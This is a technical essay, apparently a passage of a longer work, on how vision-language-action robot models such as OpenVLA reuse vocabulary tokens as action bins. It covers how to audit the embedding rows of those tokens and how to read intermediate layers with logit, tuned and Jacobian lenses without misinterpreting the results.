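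In *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models in Actions* (2024), Szot, Mazoure and colleagues tested whether giving actions descriptive names helps. Using LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model, they compared three ways of choosing from a fixed list of actions. In the first, the model wrote a descriptive phrase such as "pick apple". In the second, it wrote arbitrary numbers, such as "5 3" for the same action. In the third, a newly initialised output network chose the action directly.

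One test, LangR, asks a simulated household robot to rearrange objects using 70 high-level skills. The other, BabyAI, takes place in a simple grid world with actions such as "move left". The success rates for arbitrary numbers follow from the gaps that Szot and colleagues report:

| Test | Fitting words | New output network | Arbitrary numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangR | 51% | 42% | 37% |
| BabyAI | 40% | 32% | 29% |

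Using words that fit the actions also sped up learning. On LangR, where the model learned by trial and error, training with these words levelled off after about 20 million steps, while the new output network needed up to 70 million. Arbitrary numbers did worse than the new network in both tests. Szot and colleagues suggest that the model had to repurpose its knowledge to use the newly assigned tokens, which would mean that reusing tokens with unsuitable meanings can work less well than starting with outputs that have no meaning.

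How far this applies to action bins is uncertain. "Pick apple" describes a skill in words that also appear in the instructions, but no everyday word means "move 5.02 millimetres to the right". The study also used only one base model and one fine-tuning set-up.

Szot and colleagues' experiments on continuous control compared ways to encode a movement. On CALVIN, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, uniform binning succeeded in 28% of trials and direct prediction of continuous values in 68%. The best learned tokenizer, which describes a movement with a coarse code and then refines it, reached 72%. On Meta-World, another set of simulated arm tasks, binning succeeded in 75% of trials, direct prediction in 61% and the learned tokenizer in 84%. Binning did much better there, perhaps because Meta-World has only four action dimensions and CALVIN has seven. None of these methods matched movements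 to words with fitting meanings, so the experiments didn't test whether word meaning helps.

Results from Szot and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model can make good use of tokens whose old meaning is irrelevant. Switching from direct prediction to the learned tokenizer raised LLaVA's success by 4 points on CALVIN and 23 on Meta-World. The same switch lowered success by 7 and 15 points for a smaller model of the same design trained from scratch. The researchers attribute the difference to LLaVA's experience with sequences of language tokens.

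VLM2VLA provides a comparison closer to robot control. Hancock and colleagues trained two versions of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the same recordings from a real robot arm. Both versions output plans in ordinary words, but one output movements as ordinary digits and the other used the ten placeholders.

On simple tasks, the placeholder version was competitive. The gap grew on harder ones, such as picking up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who doesn't appear in the robot data. There, the version with ordinary digits scored 60% and the placeholder version 30%, with 30 trials each. The effect size is very uncertain, since a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 54 percentage points. It is also unclear whether the figures measure completed tasks or correct plans, because the paper calls them success rates but cites a chart that scores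 whether the written plan named the right object. If they measure plans, the placeholder version was already failing before it produced any movement.

The training method may have put the placeholders at a disadvantage. Hancock and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to selected parts of the model. Those parts included the attention and feed-forward layers but not the input and output rows, so the placeholders kept their rows from Gemma 3. If those ten rows were almost identical, the placeholders' scores would be too, and the model would struggle to choose the right digit. OpenVLA's training could adjust the rows of its action tokens, so a rare character in OpenVLA may be much easier to use than a placeholder in this experiment.

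The model trained with placeholders kept its knowledge of images. Across 12 benchmarks of questions about pictures, the version with ordinary digits scored higher on seven and the placeholder version on five. OpenVLA scored zero on ten of them. Hancock and colleagues attribute most of the knowledge both their versions kept to LoRA. The largest gap between the two was on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, where the version with ordinary digits scored 58.3 and the placeholder version 41.8. Training the model to write numbers with placeholders may have made it worse at answering with ordinary digits, but one benchmark is weak evidence for that.

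The results of both studies favour words or digits that fit the action. Neither study compares integers with rare characters as names for 256 bins, which is a choice on which the two versions of RT-2 differ.

### Likely misreadings by design

| Design | Action tokens | Earlier meaning | Likely mistake in a vocabulary readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 on PaLI-X | Integers 0–255 | Numbers | Taking a movement for a count or an answer, or the reverse |
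| π0-FAST, tokens 0–1023 | PaliGemma's location tokens | Image coordinates | Taking part of a movement for the position of an object |
| π0-FAST, tokens 1024–2047 | Last 1,024 entries of Gemma's vocabulary | Text | Taking part of a movement for stray text |
| RT-2 on PaLM-E | The 256 least frequent tokens | Rare text | Dismissing a clear prediction as noise |
| OpenVLA | Last 256 entries of Llama 2's vocabulary | Mostly rare characters | Taking neighbouring bins for unrelated guesses, or for foreign text |
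| MolmoAct | Last 256 entries of Qwen2's tokenizer, in order | Rare text | Crediting robot training with similarities that the base model already had |
| VLM2VLA with placeholders | Ten reserved entries | Probably none | Taking a digit for a complete movement, or for a glitch |
| NORA | 2,048 new entries | None | Assuming that neighbouring token numbers mean similar movements |
| VLM2VLA with plain text | Ordinary digits | Digits | Missing the place value, or taking a digit from elsewhere for part of a command |

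## Measuring how much word meaning a reused token keeps

A token's old meaning can mislead an analyst only to the extent that it survives robot training. Assigning a token to a bin changes none of the model's weights, although *OpenVLA* describes its 256 tokens as overwritten, and *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) describes the same step as discarding what the tokens meant in pretraining. When robot training starts, every action token still has its input and output rows from the base model, and only the training targets are new. If word meaning disappears, it does so gradually, as training changes those rows.

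The training loss gives some idea of how far each row should move, and anyone can measure the actual change if the weights are public.

### How training moves an output row

Take one action slot with hidden state h, and let c be the correct token. The loss is

L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σₛ exp(zₛ)

Differentiating with respect to the score of any token t gives

∂L/∂zₜ = pₜ − yₜ

where yₜ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Since zₜ = uₜ · h, the gradient for the output row is

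∂L/∂uₜ = (pₜ − yₜ) h

Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, with η for the step size:

uₜ ← uₜ + η (yₜ − pₜ) h

Suppose the recorded movement falls in bin 160, but the model gives that bin a probability of only 1% and prefers bin 128.

| Token | Probability | Target | Change in its output row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin 160 | 0.01 | 1 | +0.99 ηh |
| Bin 128 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 ηh |
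| "bowl" | 0.000001 | 0 | −0.000001 ηh |

The row for bin 160 moves almost a million times as far towards the hidden state as the row for "bowl" moves away from it. Once the model gives bin 160 a probability of 90%, the update to its row shrinks to 0.1 ηh.

Some ordinary words get large updates at the start of training. The base model still tends to answer in text, so it might give a word that often begins an answer a probability of 30% in the first slot. Each example then moves that word's row by −0.3 ηh until the probability drops sharply.

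Over a training run, the rows of common bins get the most pulls. Some of the movement in rare bins' rows comes from examples in which the model wrongly favoured those bins. In OpenVLA, the two end bins are more common than average. About 1% of the values in each rescaled dimension lie at or below the 1st percentile and about 1% at or above the 99th, while the average bin holds 0.39%. The rarest bins are more likely to be those just inside the ends.

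Under plain gradient descent, training greatly changes the output rows of common bins, changes those of rare bins less, and leaves those of most words almost unchanged. But developers usually train large models with Adam, an optimiser that evens out the steps by dividing each weight's step by the recent typical size of its gradients. A word's output row can therefore drift noticeably even when its gradients are tiny, until they become too small for Adam to rescale. Most words drift in roughly the same direction, away from the average hidden state in the action slots, so their positions relative to one another change much less than the rows themselves.

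### When the input row changes

A token's input row changes only when the model reads the token, which for an action token means using it to predict later parts of the same action. If the token for bin 160 fills the first slot, its input row affects the predictions for the next six, and the gradient from errors in those predictions updates the row. The gripper's token comes last, so no later action token depends on it. A token that occurred only in that slot would keep its old input row, however often the model was trained to output it.

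The reverse is true for words in the instructions. "Carrot" is never a correct answer in OpenVLA's robot training, so its output row gets only small updates. But "carrot" appears in many instructions, and training adjusts its input row whenever this improves the predicted movement. According to *Fishing for Magikarp*, if a word occurs in no instruction, only weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights towards zero, can change its input row.

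The input row of a reused token could therefore still resemble that of a Chinese character, for example, while its output row has come to represent a movement.

### Shared rows, frozen layers and adapters

OpenVLA inherits separate input and output rows for each token from Llama 2. *Fishing for Magikarp* reports that Gemma models use one row for both. π0-FAST gets its language model from Gemma through PaliGemma. A shared row gets gradients both when the model reads the token and when the token is the answer, so training on an instruction that contains "cup" can also change how the model scores "cup" as an output.

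If developers freeze the output layer, its rows can't move, and training has to change the hidden state instead:

∂L/∂h = Σₜ (pₜ − yₜ) uₜ

Each step moves h towards the row of the correct token and away from the rows of incorrect tokens to which the model gives high probability, while the rows themselves stay fixed. The other layers learn to use the old rows as labels for movements, so finding identical rows before and after training does not show that the tokens kept their word meaning. The LeRobot port of π0-FAST keeps the rows fixed by default, but its starting checkpoint may itself be a robot model whose rows had already moved.

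Low-rank adaptation can have the same effect when it doesn't cover the input and output rows, as in VLM2VLA. Low-rank adaptation adds a trainable product BA to a fixed weight matrix W, where A and B are much smaller matrices. If a rank-32 adapter does cover the output layer, every output row can change, but each change is a combination of the same 32 directions.

| Training | Output row | Input row | Example |
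|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, separate rows | Moves with every prediction | Moves when the model reads the token | OpenVLA's main training |
| All weights, shared rows | Both gradients move one row | Same row | Training from PaliGemma |
| Frozen output layer | Fixed | Fixed if shared | Default fine-tuning in the LeRobot port |
| Adapters on other layers only | Fixed | Fixed | VLM2VLA |

OpenVLA trains the full model first and offers low-rank adaptation as a way to fit it to a new robot with less computation. An adapted version may have exactly the same token rows as the released model. The adapter's configuration normally lists the layers it covers, so an analyst can check this before measuring anything. Any π0-FAST checkpoint needs the same check, because shared rows in the base model don't show which weights a later developer trained.

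### Two meanings in one row

A row can move a long way without losing its word meaning. Write the trained row as u + d, where u is the old row and d is the sum of all its changes. In a text context with hidden state g, the token's score is

(u + d) · g = u · g + d · g

When plain gradient descent trains on action slots, d is a weighted sum of the hidden states at those slots. If those hidden states point in directions unrelated to g, then d · g is close to zero and the token's score in text changes little.

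This arithmetic treats g as fixed, but training can also change the layers that produce it. RT-2 limits that damage by also training on web data, where its number tokens still appear as text. OpenVLA's training includes no such text, so a character can keep its old meaning only if robot training happens to leave it intact.

Brohan and colleagues liken RT-2's reuse of tokens to symbol tuning, which Wei and colleagues (2023) introduced. Symbol tuning uses arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for a positive review and "bar" for a negative one, and the model can work out what each label means from solved examples in the prompt. RT-2's prompt, by contrast, contains no solved examples, so the model has to store one fixed meaning for each action token in its weights. Brohan and colleagues also write that symbol tuning works well for vision-language models, but Wei and colleagues tested text-only models.

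Symbol tuning supports the idea that a model can ignore a label's usual meaning when the task calls for it. It isn't evidence that the model has lost that meaning, because the same label can mean different things in different prompts.

### How much meaning there was to lose

A reused token may have had little word meaning to begin with. If a token is never the correct answer in ordinary language training, the gradient only pushes its output row away from the hidden states. All such rows get similar pushes, so they end up pointing in a similar direction. *Fishing for Magikarp* finds these tokens by averaging the output rows of tokens known to be untrained, then measuring how close every other row is to that average. For models with separate input and output rows, it also uses the length of the input row, which weight decay shrinks towards zero if the token never appears in the input.

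Sander Land and Max Bartolo, who developed the method, tested these measures on OLMo v1.7, a language model with public training data. The measures correlated strongly with how often each token appeared in that data, over frequencies spanning ten orders of magnitude. They can therefore give a graded estimate of how well Llama 2 had learned each of OpenVLA's 256 characters, not just a list of the ones it had learned least.

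In Mistral's models, which use a tokenizer similar to Llama 2's, the most consistently under-trained tokens included single characters, one of them from the Limbu script of Nepal and India. Some of the characters OpenVLA reuses could likewise have had almost no learned meaning to begin with, in which case even completely changing their rows would destroy very little word meaning.

Llama 2's vocabulary has a token for every possible byte, including 13 bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. The tokens for those 13 bytes are convenient references for this measurement. The 64 entries that OpenVLA's developers added to the end of the table are less suitable, because they were not part of Llama 2's long language training.

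### An audit of the rows

OpenVLA is best compared with Prismatic-7B, the vision-language model that OpenVLA's developers started from. Prismatic's developers had already trained Llama 2 on about a million further examples, so an analyst who compared OpenVLA with Llama 2 would mistake some of the changes from that training for effects of robot training. An analyst should carry out each step separately for the input and output rows.

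1. Measure the change in each row. The cosine between the old row u and the new row u′ is u · u′ / (|u| |u′|). It is 1 if the direction stayed the same and 0 if the two are unrelated. The ratio |u′| / |u| shows whether the row became longer, which also affects how often its token appears in lists of top tokens. If a row of length 1 gains a perpendicular shift of length 2, the cosine falls to 0.45 even though the whole old row is still present in the sum. A low cosine alone therefore doesn't show that word meaning has gone.

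2. Compare the nearest neighbours. For each action token, list the ten rows with the highest cosines before and after robot training, and count how many appear in both lists. Neighbours outside the 256 action tokens are better evidence. Two reused characters may stay close simply because robot training moved both of them in the same direction.

3. Test whether similarity follows bin distance. For each distance k, average the cosines between rows that are k bins apart. If the rows have acquired a scale of movement, the average should fall as k grows. The base model needs the same test, since its rows may already have an order. MolmoAct's ordered symbols create one by design, and OpenVLA's neighbouring characters have similar frequencies, which can also make their rows similar. Shuffling the bin labels many times shows how strong a pattern could arise by chance. This test can't reveal a table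 that runs backwards, because the distances stay the same.

4. Repeat the measurements on tokens that were not reused. Ids 31488 to 31743, the 256 entries just before the action tokens, are also rare single characters. Adding some common words, both from robot instructions and from elsewhere, helps separate general drift from the effect of reuse.

5. Swap rows between the models. Run the base model on text in which a reused character is the correct next token, then score the final hidden state with the VLA's output rows. If the character still ranks high, its output row has kept its word meaning. To test the input row, insert the VLA's version into the base model and ask the model to repeat or translate the character.

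The swap is the most direct test of word meaning, since the other steps measure only the geometry of the rows. Prompting OpenVLA itself for the character would be harder to interpret, because a failure could come from the row or from any other layer that robot training changed.

Bin distance is the wrong measure for π0-FAST because FAST's token numbers don't form a scale of movement. The first 1,024 of them also share rows with PaliGemma's location tokens, so an orderly pattern there could well be left over from image coordinates, which would make it evidence of the old meaning.

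### Published measurements

No study appears to have published these measurements for OpenVLA's action tokens. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) makes the nearest comparison, which covers the whole vocabularies of related models. The paper trains a new token for a personal object in PaliGemma and copies the token's row into a robot model. To check whether this is reasonable, it compares PaliGemma's rows with those of π0 and π0.5.

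| Model | Mean cosine with PaliGemma's rows | Tokens still closest to their own old row |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.999999 | 99.98% |
| π0.5 | 0.946 | 98.99% to 99.13% |

π0 produces movements by flow matching, while π0.5 first learned to predict discrete tokens. The larger change in π0.5 fits the gradient argument, although the two models also differ in their training data. The researchers tested two versions of π0.5, which they had fine-tuned on different robot tasks, and got the same mean cosine to six decimal places. This suggests that most of the change came from π0.5's original training and that fine-tuning added little.

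We can learn almost nothing about the action tokens from these averages, because FAST's 2,048 tokens would make up only 0.8% of the 257,152 rows. If every FAST row had reversed direction and the other rows had stayed put, the mean cosine would have fallen by only 0.016, but it fell by 0.054. Many ordinary rows therefore changed direction while staying closest to their own old positions, as they would if they had drifted together.

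In π0.5, about 2,200 to 2,600 tokens were no longer closest to their own old row. This is close to the number of FAST tokens, but the paper doesn't list which tokens they were, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) also provides indirect evidence about the output rows of ordinary words. It sampled ten value vectors from each layer of a base model and a VLA and looked for common themes in the tokens each vector promotes. Recognisable patterns, many of them related to meaning, were about as frequent in both models. The method uses output rows to find those tokens, so the rows for ordinary words must have kept much of their arrangement. The result doesn't establish whether the rows for the reused characters did.

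For OpenVLA's output rows, the audit could have several outcomes:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Little change and no bin order | The other layers use the old rows as arbitrary labels |
| Bin order, and the swap test no longer finds the character | Action meaning has replaced most of the word meaning |
| Bin order, and the swap test still finds the character | The row carries both meanings |
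| Large change, no bin order, and a failed swap test | The row has lost its word meaning, and the order of movements is stored elsewhere |
| The same change as in the control tokens | General drift, with no visible effect of reuse |

OpenVLA could distinguish small movements from large ones even if the rows for its bins showed no order. The network can favour bins near 160 by producing a hidden state that matches several unrelated rows at once. Hancock and colleagues' placeholder model handled simple tasks even though training never changed the rows of its ten placeholders.

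### Commands in Chinese

Input rows matter most when a user's instruction contains an overwritten character. If the character has id 31840, OpenVLA uses the same row for it as for a previous movement in bin 160. The tokenizer gives no warning, but a program can detect the problem by checking the tokenized instruction for ids from 31744 to 31999.

Most Chinese characters don't have this problem, but many have another. Llama 2's vocabulary has over 600 Chinese tokens, according to *Ziya2* (2023), so even if all 256 action tokens were Chinese, more than 340 others would remain. Characters without their own token are split into byte tokens. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023) reports that each such character takes three or four tokens, and that the same byte tokens also serve other languages, which makes it harder for a model to learn what the characters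 mean. OpenVLA can therefore fail on a Chinese command that contains no action tokens.

*Beyond English* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *When Does Language Matter?* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2026) both tested OpenVLA-OFT on translated instructions. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA in which Kim and colleagues replaced action tokens with continuous outputs. It started from OpenVLA's weights, so its input rows are probably close to OpenVLA's. The table shows the change in average success on LIBERO compared with English, in percentage points. The middle column shows results after Chen and colleagues put some key words back into English.

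| Instruction | Chen and colleagues | With English key words | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | −28.6 | −14.3 | −31.8 |
| Chinese | −28.6 | −25.3 | −45.4 |
| Arabic | −29.8 | −17.0 | −46.3 |
| Russian | −27.8 | −17.4 | Not tested |
| None | −27.5 | – | – |

In Chen and colleagues' fully translated test, French commands did as badly as Chinese ones, and both did about as badly as no instruction. French uses common letters, so its commands should contain hardly any overwritten characters. Weak multilingual training is enough to explain this result. The test also can't rule out an effect of overwriting, because overwriting could hardly worsen the performance of a model that already ignores the instruction.

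The mixed-language test is more suggestive. Using English key words recovered 10 to 14 points in French, Russian and Arabic, but only 3 in Chinese. The smaller gain in Chinese could be due to overwritten characters in the rest of the sentence, the long runs of byte tokens, or a difference in how much of each sentence stayed untranslated.

Dong and colleagues found a clear gap between Chinese and French, but Arabic did slightly worse than Chinese. Arabic has a small alphabet, and few of its letters are likely to be among the 256 rarest characters, so overwriting is a poor explanation for the overall pattern.

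The base model's training has a much clearer effect. Chen and colleagues also tested a robot model built on Qwen3-VL, which had learned from English and Chinese data. This robot model has the same style of output as OpenVLA-OFT. Its success rate fell by only 7 points in Chinese, compared with 39 in French.

To isolate the effect of overwriting, researchers could add one overwritten character to an otherwise unchanged English command, then repeat the test with a rare character just outside the action range. They could then restore the overwritten character's original input embedding row from Prismatic, but only where the character appears in the instruction. If this restored the robot's behaviour, the changed row would be the cause. If a Chinese command still failed after the same repair, the more likely cause would be the model's weak grasp of Chinese.

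## Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens

The logit lens is the simplest tool for finding the depth at which OpenVLA determines a movement. It applies the model's output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. Comparing output rows shows which hidden states would raise a token's score, but it doesn't show this depth.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, which applied it to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The first layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right general kind, and the readings often came close to the final prediction well before the last layer. In one exception, a sentence repeated an earlier phrase and GPT-2 correctly predicted the word "plasma" again, but the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

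### The formula

For the hidden state h_ℓ after layer ℓ, the lens computes a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z_ℓ = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

W_U is the stack of output rows, and norm is the model's final normalisation. In Llama 2, and so in OpenVLA, this is

norm(h) = g ⊙ h / √(mean of hᵢ²)

where g is a learned list of scales, one per dimension, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, as it does at the real output.

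Some accounts, including the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), write the formula without the normalisation. Without the division, the probabilities become sharper or flatter depending on the length of the hidden state, and without g, the order of the tokens can also change. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) gives the rule of applying the matching normalisation to any hidden state that hasn't already been through it. Hugging Face's code for Llama returns the last hidden state after normalisation and the earlier ones before it, so a loop that normalises every state will normalise the last one twice. An easy test is to check that the last layer's reading is identical to the model's actual scores.

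Each layer adds an update to the hidden state, so the final hidden state equals h_ℓ plus the updates from all later layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) explains that the logit lens sets those later updates to zero. The logit lens therefore gives the output of a shortened model that nobody trained.

### When a layer uses other coordinates

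A layer can hold the right information in a form that the output rows don't match. *interpreting GPT* gives the example of a model in which every layer first rotates the hidden state. The rotation would lose no information, and later layers could undo it, but the lens would print nonsense. The post suggests that GPT-2 mostly keeps one set of coordinates because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, and because weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones, though neither guarantees that the coordinates stay the same.

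Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens works less well on other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next token.

That second fault would be easy to miss in OpenVLA because, from the second slot onwards, the input token is itself an action token. If the model has just produced bin 160 as a sideways shift and an early layer merely repeats it, the lens shows bin 160 at the position that predicts the next shift. This looks like an early prediction of that next shift. An analyst can test for this by swapping in a different previous token and checking whether the reading changes to match.

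The lens can also be biased towards certain tokens whatever the input. Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging the lens's probabilities over many texts and comparing them with the final layer's average. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. The same measure gave 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of two Pythia models, one of them 75 times the size of the other. In a robot policy, the lens might decode a middle layer as the same small leftward movement in every frame because that token's row in the unembedding matrix aligns with the layer's average hidden state.

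The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, tries to correct both problems. It adds a trained translation for each layer:

z_ℓ = W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ changes the coordinates, and the vector b_ℓ stands in for the average of the missing updates. Training adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ, to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. Training doesn't use the correct answers, so it doesn't reward the lens for learning information the model lacks. On the language models in the study, the tuned lens was less biased and predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth.

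Using a tuned lens on OpenVLA raises a problem that text models don't have. At action positions, the final layer gives nearly all its probability to action tokens. If the lens is trained only at those positions, its constant b_ℓ can push every reading towards action tokens, even at a layer that contains no information about movement. The action mass would then be high from the first layer on, so plotting it would be useless. Such a lens could still help estimate which movement a layer predicts, provided it beats a baseline that always predicts the slot's average.

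A translation trained on text avoids this. Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens on LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, with Vicuna's own output rows. The lens did almost as well as one trained on Vicuna. But Vicuna still writes text, unlike OpenVLA, where the same transfer may fail.

A newer correction, the Jacobian lens, comes from Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a small change in a layer's hidden state affects the final hidden states, averages this effect over a thousand prompts, and uses the resulting matrix J_ℓ in place of A_ℓ:

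J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The average covers the current position and all later ones. For text, this lets the lens find words the model may use later. In OpenVLA, it would mix up the slots, because all seven share the same 256 tokens. A high score for bin 160 at the first slot might come from an effect on the fifth, where the token means a rotation. The paper also tests a version that counts only the current position, which would suit action tokens better.

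It is not yet clear how well the Jacobian lens works on other models. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. On the much smaller GPT-2, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that even the best setting ranked the target words roughly 100 times lower than the plain logit lens did. Anthropic's paper describes the readings from about the first third of the layers as noisy.

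### From a list of tokens to a movement

At a position that predicts an action, the lens needs a few more steps before its output means anything to a roboticist.

1. Choose the slot, and read the hidden states at the position before it, where the model predicts its token. OpenVLA has 33 hidden states at each position, counting the one before the first layer, so a single control step gives 231 readings.

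2. Compute probabilities over the whole vocabulary and relabel the action tokens with their bins, using the lookup table. The action mass is the sum over all 256 of them:

 M_ℓ = Σ_b p_ℓ(b)

3. Renormalise within the action tokens, so that their probabilities add up to one:

 q_ℓ(b) = p_ℓ(b) / M_ℓ

4. Convert to an expected movement and a spread, with x̂_b for the decoded value of bin b:

 μ_ℓ = Σ_b q_ℓ(b) x̂_b

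 σ_ℓ = √( Σ_b q_ℓ(b) (x̂_b − μ_ℓ)² )

5. Plot M_ℓ, μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ against the layer number, with a separate plot for each slot.

If a layer holds no information and gives every token the same score, the action mass is 256/32,064, or 0.8%. The expected movement is 0.004 and the spread is 0.58, in units where the full range runs from −1 to +1. The expected movement alone would look just like a command to stay still. The spread distinguishes the two cases, since a confident prediction of no movement has a spread close to zero.

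Values in the gripper slot usually sit at the two ends of the range, so this slot needs a different measure, the share of q_ℓ near each end.

One frame isn't enough to show that a layer predicts movements. A better test is to repeat the procedure on several hundred frames and check whether μ_ℓ rises and falls with the movement the model outputs. A layer that favours the same shift on every frame fails this test, even if its spread is narrow.

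The curve may rise slowly. *PAIR* (2026) used linear decoders to recover movements from each layer of a policy with continuous outputs. The share of variation the decoders explained rose from layer to layer, reaching 84% at the final block. That policy has no action bins, so OpenVLA's curve could look different.

### A toy layer

Suppose the instruction is "pick up the carrot" and the hand is above the carrot. An analyst applies the lens to a middle layer at the position that predicts the vertical shift. On this robot, positive values mean up, and the range is ±20 millimetres. The lens gives these probabilities:

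| Token | Probability | Bin | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "up" | 0.30 | None | None |
| id 31904 | 0.10 | 96 | 5.02 mm down |
| id 31905 | 0.08 | 95 | 5.18 mm down |
| id 31906 | 0.07 | 94 | 5.33 mm down |
| Many other words | 0.45 in total | None | None |

A standard logit-lens plot prints only the top token, so it would show "up" and omit the three action tokens. In a longer list, they would appear as three unrelated characters.

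The action mass is 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.07 = 0.25. Dividing by it gives the three bins shares of 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28. The expected movement is then

0.40 × 5.02 + 0.32 × 5.18 + 0.28 × 5.33 = 5.16 mm down

with a spread of 0.13 millimetres. The same hidden state therefore gives the word "up" and a precise movement down.

The two readings don't contradict each other, because they support different claims. The first shows that this hidden state matches the output row for "up" better than any other row, but not that the hand is about to rise. The word may come from the instruction, which contains it, or from what the base model learned about which words follow "pick". The second shows that the layer already favours a small range of downward movements over all other movements. Action tokens hold 25% of the probability, about 30 times what they would hold if all tokens had equal scores, so this preference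 is probably not an artefact of renormalising. But it doesn't show that the robot will move down by 5.16 millimetres, since later layers can still change the scores.

The logit lens is usually described as showing what the model would output if it stopped at a given layer. Taken literally, this leads to an odd result here, because OpenVLA's released code turns any ordinary word into the largest positive movement. If the model stopped at this layer and took its top token, the hand would move 19.9 millimetres up. Under RT-2's rule, which allows only action tokens, it would move 5.02 millimetres down.

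Top-token plots also understate movements relative to words, because a movement's probability is spread over adjacent bins while a word's is in a single token. For example, if five adjacent bins each had probability 0.08 and "up" had more than 0.08 but less than 0.40, the plot would show "up" even though the bins had more probability in total.

### Common misreadings

OpenVLA's rare characters can look like noise, or like a sign that the model is working in another language. The second interpretation would sometimes be right for a text model. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) used the logit lens to study how language models choose a script, and found readable romanised word pieces in the last ten layers. The review of Anthropic's paper describes Chinese characters meaning "what does this mean" that seem to play a part in how Qwen handles ambiguous sentences.

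In OpenVLA, the order of the bins can help show whether high-scoring Chinese characters at an intermediate layer represent words or movements. Neighbouring action tokens have unrelated word meanings, so there is no reason to expect a Chinese word meaning to raise the scores of bins 94, 95 and 96 together. If the high-scoring characters form a run of adjacent bins, they almost certainly represent a movement. A single isolated character is harder to interpret. If the scores of the 256 rare characters just below the action range also rise, the layer may favour rare characters in general.

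A change of character between layers can also look like a change of mind. If the top token is bin 96 at layer 20 and bin 95 at layer 21, the plot shows two different symbols, but the movements differ by only 0.16 millimetres. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which *interpreting GPT* prefers for comparing layers, has the same weakness, because it ignores the order of the bins just as the training loss does. A better measure adds up the differences between the cumulative probabilities Q, where Q_ℓ(b) is the total probability of all bins up to b:

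D = (2/255) Σ_b |Q_ℓ(b) − Q_final(b)|

The sum runs from bin 1 to bin 254, since bins 255 and 256 decode to the same value. D is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.008 when a narrow peak shifts by one bin and nearly 2 when the peak shifts from one end of the range to the other.

The expected movement can be misleading when the distribution has more than one peak. Suppose an obstacle stands in front of the hand, and a layer gives half the action probability to bin 64, 10 millimetres left, and half to bin 192, 10 millimetres right. The mean is zero, so a plot of μ_ℓ shows a hand that stays still, even though the layer gives no probability to staying still. The spread is 10 millimetres, but a single broad peak could have the same spread. Only the full distribution, or a list of its peaks with their probabilities, shows the two options.

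Restricting the reading to action tokens causes the most serious error, because renormalising always produces a movement. Take the toy layer again, but divide the probabilities of its three action tokens by a thousand and give the rest to words. The action mass falls to 0.025%, far below the level for equal scores. The shares are still 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28, and the reading is still 5.16 millimetres down with a spread of 0.13. The formula for q_ℓ explains why:

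q_ℓ(b) = exp(z_b) / Σ_c exp(z_c), with c running over the action tokens only

The apparent movement doesn't depend on the scores of ordinary words. Adding the same amount to every action token's score changes the action mass but not the apparent movement.

A low action mass doesn't necessarily mean that the movement is an artefact, because a layer could already rank the bins correctly while words still score higher than all of them. If μ_ℓ tracks the final movement across many frames, the layer contains information about that movement. A single frame with an action mass near zero supports no claim about a movement, and a plot should at least fade such points.

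Even a correct reading of one layer doesn't show how the model uses that information. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a browser tool for exploring language models, note that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token and that the model may rely on information that never reaches the top of the list.

### Image and instruction positions

The lens also prints tokens at the positions of the prompt and the image patches, where OpenVLA's robot training set no target.

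Readings of image patches are least informative at the last layer. A patch's hidden state can influence the movement only if a later position attends to it in the next layer. No layer follows the last one, so a patch's final hidden state has no effect on the robot and received no gradient during robot training. Training still changed the last layer's weights, because the action positions use them too, and those weights may now push patches towards action tokens as a side effect. If the lens shows bin 96 over a picture of a carrot, the model doesn't necessarily associate that movement with the carrot. Running the same image through Prismatic, OpenVLA's base model, would show how much of the reading comes from robot training.

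In OpenVLA, image patches come before the instruction, as *VLA-Trace* (2026) notes, and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so no patch contains information from the instruction. Reading "carrot" at a patch may therefore show that the model recognised a carrot, but not that it chose the carrot as its target. Analysts can also use this to test their code, because changing the instruction while keeping the same image must leave every patch reading unchanged. The test doesn't apply to models that let image positions attend to the whole prompt.

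At instruction positions, the policy may still predict the next word, as its base model did. If the lens shows "carrot" at the second "the" in "put the spoon near the", that could be ordinary word prediction, helped by a carrot in the picture, so it is weak evidence about what the robot will do.

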